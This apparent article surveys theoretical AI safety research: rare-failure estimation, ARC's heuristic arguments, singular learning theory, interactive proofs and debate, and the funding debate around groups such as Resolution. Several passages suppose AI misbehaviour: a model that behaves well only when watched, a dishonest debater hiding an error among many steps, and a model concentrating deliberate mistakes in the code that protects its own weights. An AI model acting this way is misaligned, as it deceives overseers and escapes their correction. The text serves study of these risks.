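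If a good estimator existed, developers could use it to train a model to misbehave less often, even when nobody had found an input that causes misbehaviour. In adversarial training, they have to find such an input first and then train the model on it. A poor estimator would be worse than useless, since the model might only learn to lower the estimate without misbehaving less.

### Heuristic arguments

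Proofs about small transformers tend to fail because they have to assume that many small leftover errors all go in the same direction. In its main research programme, ARC accepts what it calls heuristic arguments, which assume that such errors are unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. These arguments can be wrong, so they are weaker than proofs, but unlike sampling, they use what is known about how the network computes its answers.

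In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, says the rule behind the programme is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is estimating what share of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, a little over a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers do, an ordinary pollster would estimate 60%. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that even and odd are equally likely and that one number's result carries no information about another's. It therefore counts the 100 checked numbers as observed but still estimates 50% for the rest, so the overall estimate stays at almost exactly 50%.

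The heuristic estimate is much better here, because mathematicians have proved that the share approaches one half. However, they have not proved that the results for different numbers are unrelated in the way the argument assumes.

The two-unit network used earlier to illustrate proofs shows how the idea applies to AI. Its output was

$$y=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose now that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the average output? Adding two independent quantities adds their variances, so $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ each follow a bell curve with variance 2. The average of $\max(0,z)$ for such a curve is $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.564, so the average output is

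$$\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\approx 1.128.$$

Nobody has run the network. To get within about 1% of this answer by sampling, one would typically need some 10,700 runs.

The calculation is exact for this network because it has only one layer of hidden units. In a deeper network, the second layer receives inputs that no longer follow a bell curve and that depend on one another. ARC's method describes the distribution of these inputs with a list of numbers called cumulants. The first two are the mean and the variance, and the third measures lopsidedness. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Keeping more cumulants takes more computation and usually gives a better answer.

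This method is ARC's best result so far on neural networks. For multilayer perceptrons, the same basic design as the ACAS Xu networks, it estimates the average output to a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. But that accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, whereas safety concerns are about trained networks. Training gives a network structure, and a method designed for networks without structure can be badly wrong on it.

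ARC hopes to deal with this by giving the estimator a description of the structure as a kind of advice. This hope rests on the principle that whenever something happens that would be absurdly unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a reason that someone could in principle write down. Mathematicians might find this principle either obvious or outrageous. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

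The plan would also be difficult for government testers to carry out, because it requires access to the model during training. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. A model's weights could in theory be scrambled in the same way, and then analysing the finished model would not help. ARC therefore wants to follow the network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. An institute could not do this with only the finished weights, and most developers do not grant access even to those.

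### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory also looks at training. It tries to explain why a network settles on one solution when many others fit the data about as well. Its central formula comes from the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. For a solution with average loss $L$ on $n$ training examples, the free energy is approximately

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n.$$

An idealised learner that weights every possible parameter setting by how well it explains the data favours the solution with the lowest free energy. Free energy falls as a solution fits the data more accurately and rises with its complexity, which the learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures.

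The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how many parameter settings near a solution do almost as well as the solution itself. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of the region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. If a network had a single parameter $w$ and its excess loss were $w^2$, the region would be the interval from $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ would be 1/2. If the excess loss were $w^4$, the loss would be flatter near its minimum and $\lambda$ would be 1/4. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10. A small $\lambda$ therefore means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

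In classical statistics, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be far smaller, because many changes to the weights make no difference to the output. This is why the theory is called "singular", and why the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complicated a network's solution is.

Suppose an accurate but intricate solution has a loss of 0.10 and a learning coefficient of 60, while a cruder one has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10.

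| Training examples | Free energy, intricate solution | Free energy, crude solution | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,553 | 1,192 | Crude |
| 100,000 | 10,691 | 11,115 | Intricate |

The learner switches at about 54,500 examples, so the theory predicts that a network can change how it solves a task quite suddenly, even when nothing in the data is unusual.

Researchers can't calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a real network, but they can estimate it near the current weights by changing those weights slightly at random and measuring how quickly the loss rises. In 2024, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this throughout the training of a small language model. The estimates divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then longer phrases, and later formed the parts that let it continue a pattern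 from earlier in the same text. The loss curve alone would not have shown all of the boundaries between these stages clearly.

The learning coefficient can reveal that something inside a model has changed, but not what has changed or whether the change is cause for concern. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as an open question whether the coefficient could predict when a model becomes less honest. The formula also describes an idealised learner with a great deal of data, whereas developers train networks by many small adjustments. Researchers are still studying how closely the two agree.

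The most important case for safety may be one where the two solutions have the same loss. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when watched could do equally well in training. The formula would then favour the one with the smaller $\lambda$, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen that preference. Nobody can yet compute which model has the smaller $\lambda$.

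### How a weak checker can examine a stronger system

Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied how a checker with little computing power can test the claims of a much more powerful party it doesn't trust. In an interactive proof, the checker asks that party questions, often random ones, and has only a small probability of accepting a false claim. If a party making a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

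*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) applies interactive proofs to machine learning by training a model to give an answer together with a proof that the answer is correct. The researchers demonstrated this with a small transformer that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author, helped invent interactive proofs and now sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

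For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. The model can prove this by also giving the numbers 7 and −3, because

$$7\times462-3\times1071=21.$$

The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so none can be larger than 21. If the model had answered 7, no proof would have worked, because every combination of 462 and 1,071 is a multiple of 21.

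The checker is guaranteed to reject wrong answers on every input, whichever model produced them. The model learns in training to give correct answers with valid proofs, so its success is guaranteed only on average. This is safer than the reverse, because a failed proof makes the model less useful but never lets an error through. The method needs a task with a precise definition of a right answer, so it would suit much of the verified software that ARIA is funding but would not help anyone decide whether a piece of advice is honest.

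In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system judges. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each for the value halfway through. If the two values differ, the mistake is in the first half, and if they agree, it is in the second. The judge repeats this on the half with the mistake, and after 20 questions only one step remains, which the judge can check by hand. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2023 that debates can be designed so that the honest side wins with a moderate amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power.

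Arguments about the real world rarely break down so neatly. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps with a mistake hidden in one of them. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but have no practical way to find the mistake, and a judge who checks one step at random will find it only 0.1% of the time.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a way round this, called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them hold is

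$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%.$$

The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the mistake. If the prover disagrees with the probability the estimator gives a particular step, the debate moves to that step. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

The proof needs an assumption called stability. In the example, raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 90%, and no judge could tell 99.9% from 99.99%. The theorem covers only questions that have an argument less sensitive than this, and it isn't clear how many important questions do. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that mistakes in different steps are independent. The institute's agenda lists correlated mistakes as a danger, because an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence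 that look independent but all come from one source.

UK AISI lists further gaps between these theorems and a trained model. The guarantees apply only if training gets close enough to an equilibrium, where neither system can do better by changing its strategy, and nobody knows how to check that it has. Even then, the model is honest only in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, a model that makes a million decisions gets about 1,000 of them wrong. A company could probably tolerate that if the errors were random, but a model that could choose where to make them might concentrate them all in the code that protects its own weights.

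Debate seems to have a more complete theory than rare-behaviour estimation, heuristic arguments or singular learning theory. Rare-behaviour estimation is probably the easiest for a newcomer to start on, because it has a benchmark with a clear score.

### Slow research and short deadlines

Official plans recognise work of this kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It puts verification under development, alongside specification and design, and its definition of verification is broad enough to include a theorem about debate. Estimating rare failures fits better under risk assessment, where the document calls for more precise measurement. Because the categories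 are based on purpose, a government can't use them to decide how to divide spending between theorems and near-term tests.

The argument for public money is partly that companies have little reason to pay for ideas that won't improve their next model. OpenAI made a similar argument when it joined the Alignment Project. According to Business Today, the company wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods did not scale, and thought outside teams could pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans. The project's total of £27 million is also small, less than half of what ARIA committed to Safeguarded AI.

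The obvious objection is that the results may come too late, and some of the researchers make it themselves. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him, and a doctorate takes longer than that. In 2026 Irving, several members of the institute's Alignment Team and Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory, set up a non-profit called Resolution to do theoretical research much faster, largely by having AI models do part of it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that such research now moves "at academic speed" while AI developers move much faster.

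Resolution's founders argue that theory suits automation because proofs distinguish real progress from apparent progress better than experiments do. That seems right for well-posed conjectures, which AI models have recently become good at. But choosing the right definitions is often the hard part, and a proof checker can't assess a definition such as the stability assumption in debate. Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time and that all of its research bets could fail. It also aims to prove its guarantees only under assumptions about training that real networks may not satisfy, not for neural networks themselves.

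Other researchers think the work may not be needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. He expects developers to notice and correct their mistakes from one model to the next. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's programme, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

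Correcting mistakes from one model to the next works for mistakes that people can see. Developers can't correct a failure that happens once in a billion uses, or only when nobody is watching, until it has done damage. This is the best reason to keep funding the work even if Garriga-Alonso is right about most failures, though the results will take just as long to arrive.

Resolution's grant is worth up to $160 million, nearly five times the Alignment Project's total. With that much private money available for experienced theorists, a public fund might do more good by supporting people at the start of their careers. Resolution does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it worries that it may reduce their opportunities by recruiting the people who would otherwise train them.
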